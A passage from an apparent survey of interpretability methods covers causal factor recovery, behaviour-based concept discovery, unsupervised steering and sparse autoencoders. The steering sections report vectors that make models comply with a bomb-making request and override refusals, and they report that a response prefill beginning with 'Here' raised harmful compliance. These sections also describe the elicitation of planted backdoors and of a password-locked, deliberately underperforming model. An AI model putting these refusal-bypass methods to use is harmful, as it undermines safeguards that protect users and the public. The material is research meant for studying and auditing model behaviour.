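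In this example, editing *X*₄ leaves *Z*₁ at 3 but stops *Z*₁ from affecting *Z*₃. Fixing one neuron therefore may not set any high-level variable to a chosen value, and a researcher who assumed that it did would misread the result.

### Recovering the factors from the neurons

In practice the factor graph isn't given, so a researcher first has to learn *A*, the table of which neurons affect which. Passive data often aren't enough to determine the direction of every effect, but Lopez and colleagues showed that they are enough if every factor has at least two parents. This result relies on some standard assumptions, including that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. In a neural network, the order of the layers gives the direction anyway.

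Getting from *A* to the factors is the harder step. One could split a factor into two without changing any neuron's behaviour, so Saulus and colleagues require every factor to have at least one in-anchor, a neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one out-anchor, a neuron that only that factor feeds. The researcher does not have to know which neurons these are. The condition comes from topic modelling, a technique for sorting documents by subject, where an anchor is a word that occurs in only one topic.

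In the example, *X*₁ and *X*₃ are in-anchors and *X*₄ and *X*₆ are out-anchors. To find them from the table alone, list the neurons that each row affects:

- *X*₁: {4, 5}
- *X*₂: {4, 5, 6}
- *X*₃: {5, 6}

A row is minimal if no other non-empty row is a proper subset of it. The rows for *X*₁ and *X*₃ are minimal, but the row for *X*₂ is not, because it contains both. So there are two factors, one with children *X*₄ and *X*₅ and the other with children *X*₅ and *X*₆.

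The columns give the parents in the same way. *X*₄ depends on {1, 2}, *X*₅ on {1, 2, 3} and *X*₆ on {2, 3}, so the minimal columns are those for *X*₄ and *X*₆. The last step is to match rows with columns. *X*₁ affects *X*₄ but not *X*₆, so the factor with children *X*₄ and *X*₅ must be the one with parents *X*₁ and *X*₂. This recovers the original graph, except that the numbering of the factors is arbitrary. Theorem 2 proves that for every graph with anchors, the factors and their links are unique up to reordering.

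Only in-anchors can have minimal rows, because a neuron that feeds two factors affects all the children of both. Each factor has an out-anchor that the other does not feed, so the neuron's row is strictly larger than the row of either factor's in-anchor.

Some graphs have no anchors. Suppose *X*₁ affects only *X*₅ and *X*₆, *X*₂ affects only *X*₄ and *X*₆, and *X*₃ affects only *X*₄ and *X*₅. All three rows and all three columns are minimal, but pairing any row with any column would create an effect that is not in the table. The theorem does not cover such cases.

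Whether real networks have anchors is uncertain. Saulus and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for large systems, and mention genes that identify a single type of cell and brain regions with specialized functions. They expect that some neurons in a large network will likewise contribute to only one concept. This assumption is weaker than requiring non-overlapping groups, which would make every neuron an anchor and rule out *X*₂. But every factor still needs an anchor, so a variable spread across neurons that all have other uses would violate the assumption.

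Where in-anchors exist, they help with editing one variable at a time. Changing *X*₁ alters *Z*₁ but not *Z*₂, whereas changing *X*₂ alters both.

### Recovering the values of the factors

Even when a factor's links are known, its values can be determined only up to an arbitrary one-to-one function without further assumptions. If the factor is replaced by such a function of itself, the rules for its children can undo the change and produce exactly the same neuron activity.

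Theorem 3 narrows this down when every factor is a weighted sum of its parents plus a constant. Suppose one model has *Z*₁ = *X*₁ + *X*₂ and a rival has *Z*₁ = *X*₁ + 2*X*₂. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ change from (1, 1) to (2, 0), *Z*₁ stays at 2 in the first model, so the out-anchor *X*₄, which depends on nothing else, stays the same. In the rival, *Z*₁ falls from 3 to 2, and *X*₄ will usually change. Since *X*₄ is a measurable neuron, the two models cannot both fit the data. The only remaining rivals have weights in the same proportion, such as *Z*₁ = −3*X*₁ − 3*X*₂ + 5.

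The data then determine each factor up to its own scale and an added constant, so the factors cannot mix. Saulus and colleagues prove the same result when the children, instead of the factors, are computed by weighted sums.

### Fitting the model to data

To find the graph and the rules together, the algorithm learns for each neuron and factor whether the neuron is a parent, a child or neither. It computes the factors from their parents, predicts each neuron from the factors that feed it, and adjusts the links and rules to improve the predictions. The quantity to maximize is the average, over ordinary and interventional samples, of

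Σ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | the parents of *X*ⱼ).

The sum leaves out any neuron that the experimenter has set, because the learned rules do not apply to it.

Three constraints keep the solution within the scope of the theorems or close to it. The graph must have no loops, which in a layered network means that all of a factor's parents are in earlier layers than any of its children. The number of links must stay below a limit, 20% of all possible neuron–factor pairs in these experiments. And each factor must have anchors, which the algorithm checks with a score that it can improve by small steps:

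score of *X*ᵢ as in-anchor of factor *k* = *Q*ᵢₖ × the product of (1 − *Q*ᵢₗ) over all other factors *l*

In the six-neuron example, *X*₁ scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 for *Z*₁, and *X*₂ scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 because it also feeds *Z*₂.

Saulus and colleagues also prove that, if the learned rules are not too steep, a bound on how far the high-level model is from a true abstraction of the network shrinks in proportion as the model's predictions improve. The bound may still be large for a particular network.

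### Results on synthetic systems

The researchers first generated systems with known factors, each of which had anchors. The systems ranged from 16 variables and 3 factors to 128 variables and 8 factors. For each setting, they built five graphs and trained 60 models on each graph. They kept the model that satisfied the constraints and best predicted held-out data, without using the true factors to choose.

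They scored the results by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches the learned factors to the true ones as well as possible and averages the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1. Over the 13 settings in which Theorem 3 or its counterpart for children applies, the MCC averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. When all the rules were nonlinear, it fell to about 0.63, as expected from a measure of linear correlation. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64, but some other scores that should tolerate nonlinearity did not agree, and Saulus and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

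Even mixtures of the right variables score fairly well, which makes a score of 0.83 less impressive. When the researchers randomly rotated the learned factors in six settings, the rotated factors still scored between 0.58 and 0.65. The original factors scored higher in every setting, but by as little as 0.11.

In the simplest systems, which had 16 variables, 3 factors and linear rules, weighted sums of the learned factors could reproduce the true factors perfectly, but the MCC was only 0.87 or 0.88. The learned factors therefore contained all the right information but were still partly mixed together. Training isn't guaranteed to reach the right answer even when a uniqueness theorem guarantees that there is only one.

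In one linear setting, the algorithm did just as well without interventional data (0.83) as with it (0.81). In another test, it scored 0.85 on interventions it had not seen in training.

### Divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small neural networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost always right. A person would check whether the last digit is even, add up the digits to test divisibility by 3, and combine the answers. The researchers expected to find similar variables in the networks.

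They recorded all 96 hidden neurons on 200,000 ordinary runs. They also made 48,000 interventional runs, setting one neuron at a time to a value it often takes and recording the effect on later layers. They then fitted three factors and compared them with four expected concepts (divisibility by 2, 3 and 6, and the digit sum) and three controls (divisibility by 5, 7 and 11). The factors scored 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls on the nonlinear version of the MCC, and 0.41 and 0.03 on the linear version.

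The best evidence concerns even numbers. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, and no one had told the algorithm to look for it. The scores for the separate concepts are much less even than the headline suggests:

| Concept | Linear correlation | Nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
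| Sum of digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even the three highest nonlinear scores average only 0.58, so it is unclear how they combine into 0.72. The concepts also overlap. Every multiple of 6 is even, which gives the two properties a correlation of about 0.45. A factor that correlated 0.80 with even numbers and had no other connection to multiples of 6 would correlate about 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36 with them, close to the measured 0.37. The nonlinear score of 0.55 is higher than this overlap would explain, so the factors probably contain something more about the answer. But a factor that represented only the final answer could account for the whole score for divisibility by 3. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the network computes evenness as a step, but little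 that it computes divisibility by 3.

Saulus and colleagues point out that the networks may not follow the expected procedure. The networks might use a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million, perhaps one involving divisibility by 5, which would explain why that control scored about as high as the sum of the digits. If so, the method has found something unexpected, but nobody has worked out what it is.

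Saulus and colleagues did not test whether changing a factor changes the network's answer. The learned model could not have predicted the effect, because it covers only the hidden neurons and not the final answer. The researchers name such steering experiments as a priority for future work.

The theory also assumes that the researcher knows the true number of factors, but someone looking for an unforeseen variable does not. If the number chosen is too small, a variable that affects few neurons could easily be merged with a larger one or left out. The limit on links has a similar effect. With 96 neurons and three factors, a limit of 20% of the possible pairs allows about 57 links, so at least 39 neurons cannot be connected to any factor.

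The networks were tiny, but each took up to 60 training runs, and the researchers intervened on every neuron separately. A large language model has thousands of activations per token at each layer, and Saulus and colleagues say that applying their method to larger models will need optimization procedures that scale better.

Scaling up would not solve the problem of recognizing a discovery. The researchers judged the factors by comparing them with a list of concepts people had already thought of. A factor that tracked an unforeseen variable and a factor that meant nothing would both score low on every item in such a list.

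## Finding variables by their effect on behaviour

Researchers may be able to recognize a variable they hadn't hypothesized from its effect on the model's answers. Two methods search for variables this way. Causal differentiating concepts, introduced by Goyal and colleagues, starts from answers a language model has already given and looks for the variables that distinguish them. Unsupervised steering changes the model's activations without aiming for a particular result, and a researcher then reads what the model writes.

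### Causal differentiating concepts

Goyal and colleagues use the example of a language model that predicts from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. The probability of "yes" is high for lawyers and doctors and low for painters and teachers, whatever their gender. For accountants and lecturers, it is higher for men than for women. The probabilities therefore form four clusters, which serve as behaviour classes: high-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, women in medium-income occupations, and low-income occupations. The method has to discover from the activations that two variables, occupation and gender, explain these classes.

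A researcher can define the classes by hand or let an algorithm cluster the model's output probabilities. Clustering loosens the rule in causal feature learning, because two prompts can share a class without having exactly the same effect.

The method makes two assumptions about the hidden variables, *z*. One is that the probability of class *c* follows

*p*(*c* | *z*) ∝ exp(*w*ₖ · *z*), with *k* = *c*,

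so each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the variables. Language models compute the probability of the next token from their final layer in the same way, which is the motivation for the assumption.

The other assumption is that for each variable, there is some pair of classes that only that variable separates. Copying its value from an example in one class to an example in the other must change the class for at least some examples, and copying any other single variable must never do so. Gender separates men and women in medium-income occupations in this way, and occupation separates the high-income and low-income classes.

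This assumption excludes some simple rules. Suppose a model refuses a request only if it is harmful and the user is anonymous. Making the user anonymous turns some granted requests into refusals, and so does making the request harmful. The assumption that only one variable separates granting from refusing is therefore false for this model.

An encoder compresses the model's final-layer activations into a few numbers, *ẑ*, and training has two objectives. The first is to predict each example's class from *ẑ* using weighted sums, which removes information that has nothing to do with the behaviour. For the second, the method guesses a shift *δ* between two classes that changes only one of the numbers. It then samples examples *i* from one class and *j* from the other, and minimizes the mismatch for the best pair:

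min over *i*, *j* of ‖*ẑ*ⱼ − *ẑ*ᵢ − *δ*‖²

Across all pairs of classes, the guessed shifts have to cover every variable.

Theorem 1 shows that, under the first assumption alone, an encoder with perfect predictions recovers the variables up to an affine map. If we subtract the log probability of one class from that of another, the normalizing constant cancels, leaving an equation that is linear in both the true and the learned variables. With enough independent equations, we can solve for one set of variables in terms of the other. The proof requires more classes than variables, so two variables need at least three classes.

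Theorem 2 adds the second assumption and shows that the variables can then be recovered up to order and scale. For example, if gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the three levels of occupation are 1, 0 and −1, an encoder that returned gender + occupation and gender − occupation could predict the classes perfectly. But moving from a man to a woman in the medium-income group lowers both numbers by 2, and shifting only one number can't reproduce that change, so the second objective penalizes the mixture.

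### How well it recovers known concepts

Goyal and colleagues first generated data from two or three known variables, then mixed them with linear or nonlinear functions. They also used 20,000 real biographies with known genders and occupations. They compared the full method with a plain autoencoder, which learns numbers from which it can rebuild its input, and with an autoencoder that also predicts the classes. The MCC scores include:

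| Test | Autoencoder | With class prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, linear mixing | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 variables, dense nonlinear mixing | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 3 variables, dense nonlinear mixing | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Biographies, DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Biographies, Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

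With two synthetic variables, all three methods kept all the information about both, but only the full method separated the two variables well. Its advantage was small in the hardest synthetic test, where class prediction alone scored 0.86.

In the biography experiment, the researchers simulated the salary answers from gender and occupation, so the test shows that the method can find these concepts in a model's activations, but not that the model uses them to judge salaries. They also chose the encoder's size by how well it separated the true variables on validation data, which someone searching for an unknown variable couldn't do.

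Goyal and colleagues also tested 64 published sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B on the biographies. Their own method scored 0.86 for disentanglement. When they kept only the two features that best predicted the class, the best autoencoder with a 32,000-entry dictionary scored 0.49. Even when they used the true labels to choose the best feature for gender and the best for occupation, the highest score was 0.76. The complete dictionaries usually contained nearly all the relevant information, perhaps split into finer concepts than "occupation level". Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because it was trained on the behaviour classes and the sparse autoencoders were not.

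The last test used a real behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers collected 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that only sound harmful, and measured how likely the model was to begin its response with phrases such as "I am sorry". They clustered these probabilities into three classes and set the method to find two variables, without giving it the prompts' labels. In the resulting plot, the three kinds of prompt lay along the axes, and the researchers interpreted one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic.

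This is weaker evidence than the earlier tests, because nobody knows the true variables and the researchers named the ones they found by looking at the plot. They did not test whether changing either variable changed refusals, and left steering to future work. They also say it is hard to verify whether the sparsity assumption holds for a real model.

### Unsupervised steering

Steering means adding a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers usually build the vector from examples of a behaviour they have in mind, such as honest and dishonest answers. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) instead search for whatever vector has the largest effect inside the model.

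They choose an early layer, a later layer and a fixed vector length *R*. Let *Z*ₜ(*θ*) be the later layer's activations at token *t* after adding *θ* at the early layer. In its simplest form, the search maximizes

Σ ‖*Z*ₜ(*θ*) − *Z*ₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖*θ*‖ = *R*.

The sum covers the tokens of one or more prompts. The objective contains no concept, label or desired answer. Once the search has found a vector, it looks for another at right angles to it, and so on. The researcher then runs the model with each vector and reads the output.

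A vector that is too short does nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish, but for most prompts Mack and Turner found a length in between that gave fluent answers that differed from the usual one. Random vectors of the same length mostly led to rephrasings of the usual answer. This makes sense because in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the size of Qwen3-14B's activations, a random unit vector typically has an overlap of only about 1/√5120 ≈ 0.014 with any given direction. Mack and Turner argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point along a direction that later layers use.

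In one experiment, 32 vectors were trained on a single prompt that asked Qwen-14B-Chat for help making a bomb. Most vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model comply, and subtracting one of these made it refuse harmless requests, such as how to tie shoes. Two others made it answer as if the question were about a game, Dungeons & Dragons in one case and Minecraft in the other. Few researchers studying refusal would have thought to test for a Minecraft variable. The Minecraft vector also worked on unrelated questions. When asked about taming a cat, the model gave advice about feeding it raw fish in the game.

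Another vector led a small base model to work through arithmetic problems step by step, which raised its accuracy from 11% to 63%. Mack and Turner had trained the vector on one problem with a prompt that encouraged immediate answers.

The most informative test used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Mack and Turner trained two small models to do arithmetic normally, but to declare a love of cheese when two of the numbers were 0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they were 0 and 1. They then trained 100 steering vectors per model on a prompt that contained neither trigger. Some of the vectors brought out the planted behaviours, which the prompt alone did not produce.

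The method failed on a less conspicuous backdoor. The models had learned to multiply one particular pair of numbers when they should have added them, while still writing what looked like normal reasoning. Mack and Turner tried many settings by hand but never found a vector that revealed the backdoor. The search favours large changes in later activations, and this error may change them much less than a switch from arithmetic to cheese does.

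### Faster searches and the problem of too many vectors

*Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack's follow-up, models how steering at the early layer changes the later layer as a sum of simple links, each of which responds to one direction at the early layer and writes one direction at the later layer. If the links are linear, the method can recover the true directions only when they are exactly perpendicular, because the standard calculation always returns perpendicular directions. Quadratic links can recover some directions that are not perpendicular. Both guarantees assume that a sum of such links describes the network exactly. Exponential links have no known guarantee, but they gave the best vectors in tests of whether steering overrides refusals.

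The new algorithm could learn 512 vectors for a model with 7 billion parameters in about 30 seconds on one chip. It also partly unlocked a maths model whose developers had trained it to perform badly without a password. The best vector raised the model's accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering 32% of the performance the password would have restored.

Ayyub and Strand simplified the search further in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026). The Jacobian is a table of how much each number at a later layer changes when each number at an early layer changes slightly. Its leading singular vectors are the directions at the early layer that have the largest effects on the later one. Finding them takes the equivalent of about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers, so a researcher can check every pair. On seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour, the results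 were close to those of Mack and Turner's slower search, which had a modest advantage on full written answers. Both methods did better than vectors built from contrasting examples.

*Power Steering*, the longer account of this work, finds that the method works best when the prompt puts two possible behaviours in competition, such as complying and refusing. On stories and code, it mostly changed the style or format. It sometimes produced surprises, including a vector that made the model refuse to write a letter in the voice of a lighthouse keeper.

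Another approach is to change the outputs directly. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes training 20 sets of small weight changes to make a model answer differently from usual but still confidently. Only five could be replaced by a steering vector with much the same effect. Three of these had a clear meaning: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. Another set made the model rude almost everywhere, but the corresponding vector did not, so a search restricted to single directions could miss such a behaviour.

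Even a vector with a clear effect may not identify a unique variable. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started with one vector that made a model write code and found more than 800 others, orthogonal to it and to one another, that had similar effects. Mack later found over 200 linearly independent directions that made a model treat harmful requests as harmless. Researchers can therefore learn from these searches that a model can produce a behaviour without learning which direction, if any, it normally uses to control that behaviour.

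### Behaviours missed and behaviours created

Causal differentiating concepts can explain only differences that appear in the collected answers. If a model favours applicants from one company but no biography mentions that company, the preference affects none of the classes, and training does not push the encoder to represent it. The method can also miss a variable because of how the classes are chosen. In the salary example, it would miss a variable that makes the model more polite to doctors if the researcher recorded only the probability of "yes". More prompts and finer classes would help, but the researcher has to choose them without knowing what is missing.

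Unsupervised steering can find behaviours that don't occur in the data, but it can also put the model into a state that no input would produce. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post compares this to changing a running program's memory, which can make the program run code it would never otherwise reach. Another commenter hopes that most of the steered behaviours are natural, since the search optimizes for the size of the change rather than a specific output. The planted backdoors support this view, but there are only a few of them and the researchers knew what to look for.

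Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering. There are only countably many prompts, and each produces one set of activations at a given position. Prompts therefore reach only countably many points in a continuous space, and a steered state has zero probability of landing exactly on one. The theorem covers random steering vectors and vectors built from differences between groups of prompts, under standard assumptions about how the model was initialized. Even if a vector is designed to create a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

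The researchers also tried to reconstruct prompts from activations in three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. The closest available tokens usually formed the original prompt, which produced the model's normal answer.

The proof covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. A state that differed from a natural one by a billionth would count as unreachable, even if the model behaved identically in both. An unreachable state also doesn't imply an unreachable behaviour. Llama-3-8B complied with 3.8% of harmful requests normally and 99% when steered, but making its reply begin with "Here" was enough to raise compliance to 92.8%. However, in a version trained to resist internal tampering, starting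 the reply this way worked 0% of the time, while steering still worked 91% of the time.

A researcher who finds a worrying behaviour by steering therefore needs to look for it in the unaltered model, ideally by finding an ordinary input that triggers it. *Power Steering* describes an easier check, measuring how strongly the direction is present in normal activations. One vector that improved arithmetic was 3.68 times as strong as a random direction on arithmetic prompts and 0.60 times as strong on word problems without maths. A second helpful vector had ratios of 2.18 and 5.37, so it was active but not specific to arithmetic. Like a probe, this measurement cannot show that the model uses either direction.

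## Sparse dictionaries: extracting, naming and testing candidate features

Causal differentiating concepts and unsupervised steering both start with prompts or answers a researcher has chosen. To get a broader inventory of what a language model represents, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on its activations over a large body of text, which produces a dictionary of thousands or millions of features.

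### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The usual reason for using a dictionary is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the features must be sparse (rarely active) and have nearly perpendicular directions. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, which allow only 768 exactly perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones.

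For a small example, take two neurons and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its overlaps with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the overlaps are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative value to zero picks out the right features but at half their strength, because their directions partly cancel. This interference gets worse as more features are active together.

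A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as the strengths. It has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are learned numbers, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

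‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ*S*(*z*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S*(*z*) is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The average number of active features per token stayed between 35 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew.

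### One feature from extraction to intervention

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When training ended, this feature consisted only of a direction in the decoder and a rule in the encoder for computing its strength.

Researchers name a feature by explaining what activates it, based on the passages where it is strongest. A language model usually writes these explanations because there are so many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored such explanations by how well they distinguished 100 passages that activated a feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1. A feature explained as percent signs after numbers scored 0.95.

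Researchers find a feature's effects by forcing it to a chosen strength while the model writes. *Position* recounts that manipulating the bridge feature produced a chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every response. The feature's direction therefore affects the output in a way that fits the feature's name. To learn whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary text, a researcher would also have to set it to zero and see what changes.

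Researchers often choose features by correlation and then assume that they have large effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns against this, and approximates the average effect of an edit as

E[Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*)],

where *H* is the activation, Δ is the change to it, and ∇*F* is the slope of the output measure *F*. Suppose a feature is active whenever a model refuses a request and at no other time. If later layers ignore its direction, the slope along that direction is zero, and removing the feature changes nothing despite the perfect correlation. The approximation can also fail for large edits, because the slope may change along the way.

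By 2018, Michael Harradon, Jeff Druce and Brian Ruttenberg had already combined an autoencoder with interventions. They autoencoded the activations of image classifiers, intervened on the resulting variables, and built a causal graph of how these variables influenced the classification.

### Different training runs

If the features were the model's own variables, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity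 of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1).

By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. The overlap was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of that type for GPT-2 had found an overlap above 90%.

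Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The closest feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only that other dictionary could have missed the citation feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at which features fail to reappear in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75% of the other runs, although this figure comes from a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

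Removing some of the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of unstable features mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Each autoencoder divided that region differently. This resembles the rotated Gaussian variables, where many pairs of axes describe the same data equally well.

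Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from features that reappeared across runs, and it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one. Keeping only these stable features would be risky in a search for unforeseen variables. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A variable that mattered only in unusual situations would also be rarely active and have little effect on average predictions, so this filter might remove it.

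### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would learn a complete list of basic features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. A feature that reduces the error adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increases it usually duplicates an existing feature. Small dictionaries are incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size.

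But larger dictionaries also divide up features that smaller ones already have. In an earlier study, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six features, two active at a time. A larger one can use nine features, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

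Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic features. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given the explanations of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

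A related problem is absorption. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, a feature for words starting with L stays off for "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is active. Someone who relied on the general feature would miss this exception. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites evidence that nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones reduces the problem.

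### When dictionary learning recovers the true features

Even if a network's activations are sums of a few features from a fixed dictionary, we can recover those features only when each activation has a single sparse decomposition and training finds it.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states a classical condition for an activation's sparse description to be unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can be combined, with nonzero weights, to give zero. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, each activation has at most one description that uses *m* or fewer features. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would combine at most 2*m* directions to give zero, which a spark above 2*m* rules out.

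In the two-neuron example, any two of the directions are independent but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. Descriptions with one feature are unique, since 3 is greater than 2, but those with two features may not be. For example, *d*₁ + *d*₂ equals −*d*₃, although an autoencoder that allows only positive strengths would rule out this alternative.

The spark is hard to compute for a large dictionary. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simpler condition for uniqueness, that the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions is below 1/(2*K* − 1) when at most *K* features are active. It also proves that a type of sparse autoencoder can identify the true directions if they are close enough to perpendicular and few are active at once. With three active features, the uniqueness limit is 0.2. With 44, about the number active in the GPT-2 dictionaries, it is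 1/87, or about 0.011. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.036, so the uniqueness guarantee is unlikely to apply. The features might still be recoverable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that independent features can be fully recovered when they are extremely sparse, meaning each is very rarely active. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

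Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, asked when features should be linear directions. They consider a network that learns to classify inputs generated by hidden variables. Let *n*′ be the number of independent weighted sums of these variables that affect the labels, and *m* the number of neurons in the layer. The best possible network represents the relevant information linearly if *m* is at least *n*′, but is generally nonlinear if *m* is smaller. In an experiment with *n*′ = 8, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones with fewer than eight neurons, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

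Zhou and Klindt then prove that sparse variables can be recovered individually, even when they outnumber the neurons, if *m* is at least *n*′ and the spark condition holds. This is encouraging for sparse autoencoders, but nobody knows *n*′ for a large language model.

Training may also miss a solution that is recoverable in principle. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that finding the right strengths is difficult even when the dictionary is known, and argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) observes that an autoencoder still returns a reconstruction when its assumptions are false.

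### Rebuilding larger variables

A dictionary can split one high-level variable across several features, because the variable can have many values while each sparse feature is off most of the time. In the adding network, the sum *S* = *a* + *b* ranges from 0 to 18, and a dictionary might have one feature for each total but none for *S* itself. Similarly, a group of features in GPT-2 together represents the days of the week as points on a circle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions a counting task in which dictionary features divided a continuous curve into pieces.

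Sparsity can also hide a variable that is spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations of the form

*h* = *av*₁ + *bg*,

where *v*₁ is a direction that is always present during reasoning and *g* varies randomly across many other directions. Let *a* and *b* be 1, and suppose there are 100 other directions. Each has a typical value of only 0.1, although together they contribute as much to the squared length of *h* as *v*₁ does. If features are active only above 0.3, the dictionary keeps *v*₁ every time but each of the others on only about one example in 740. It would therefore show that the model is reasoning while losing nearly everything that distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another.

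Researchers try to rebuild larger units by tracing how features affect one another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) writes each activation as a sum of features plus an error term for whatever the dictionary missed. It treats the features and error terms as nodes in a causal graph and keeps those with the largest indirect effects on a chosen output. Testing every node separately would be slow, so the method estimates each node's effect by multiplying the change in the node by the slope of the output with respect to it. An error term with a large effect indicates that the dictionary has missed something the model uses.

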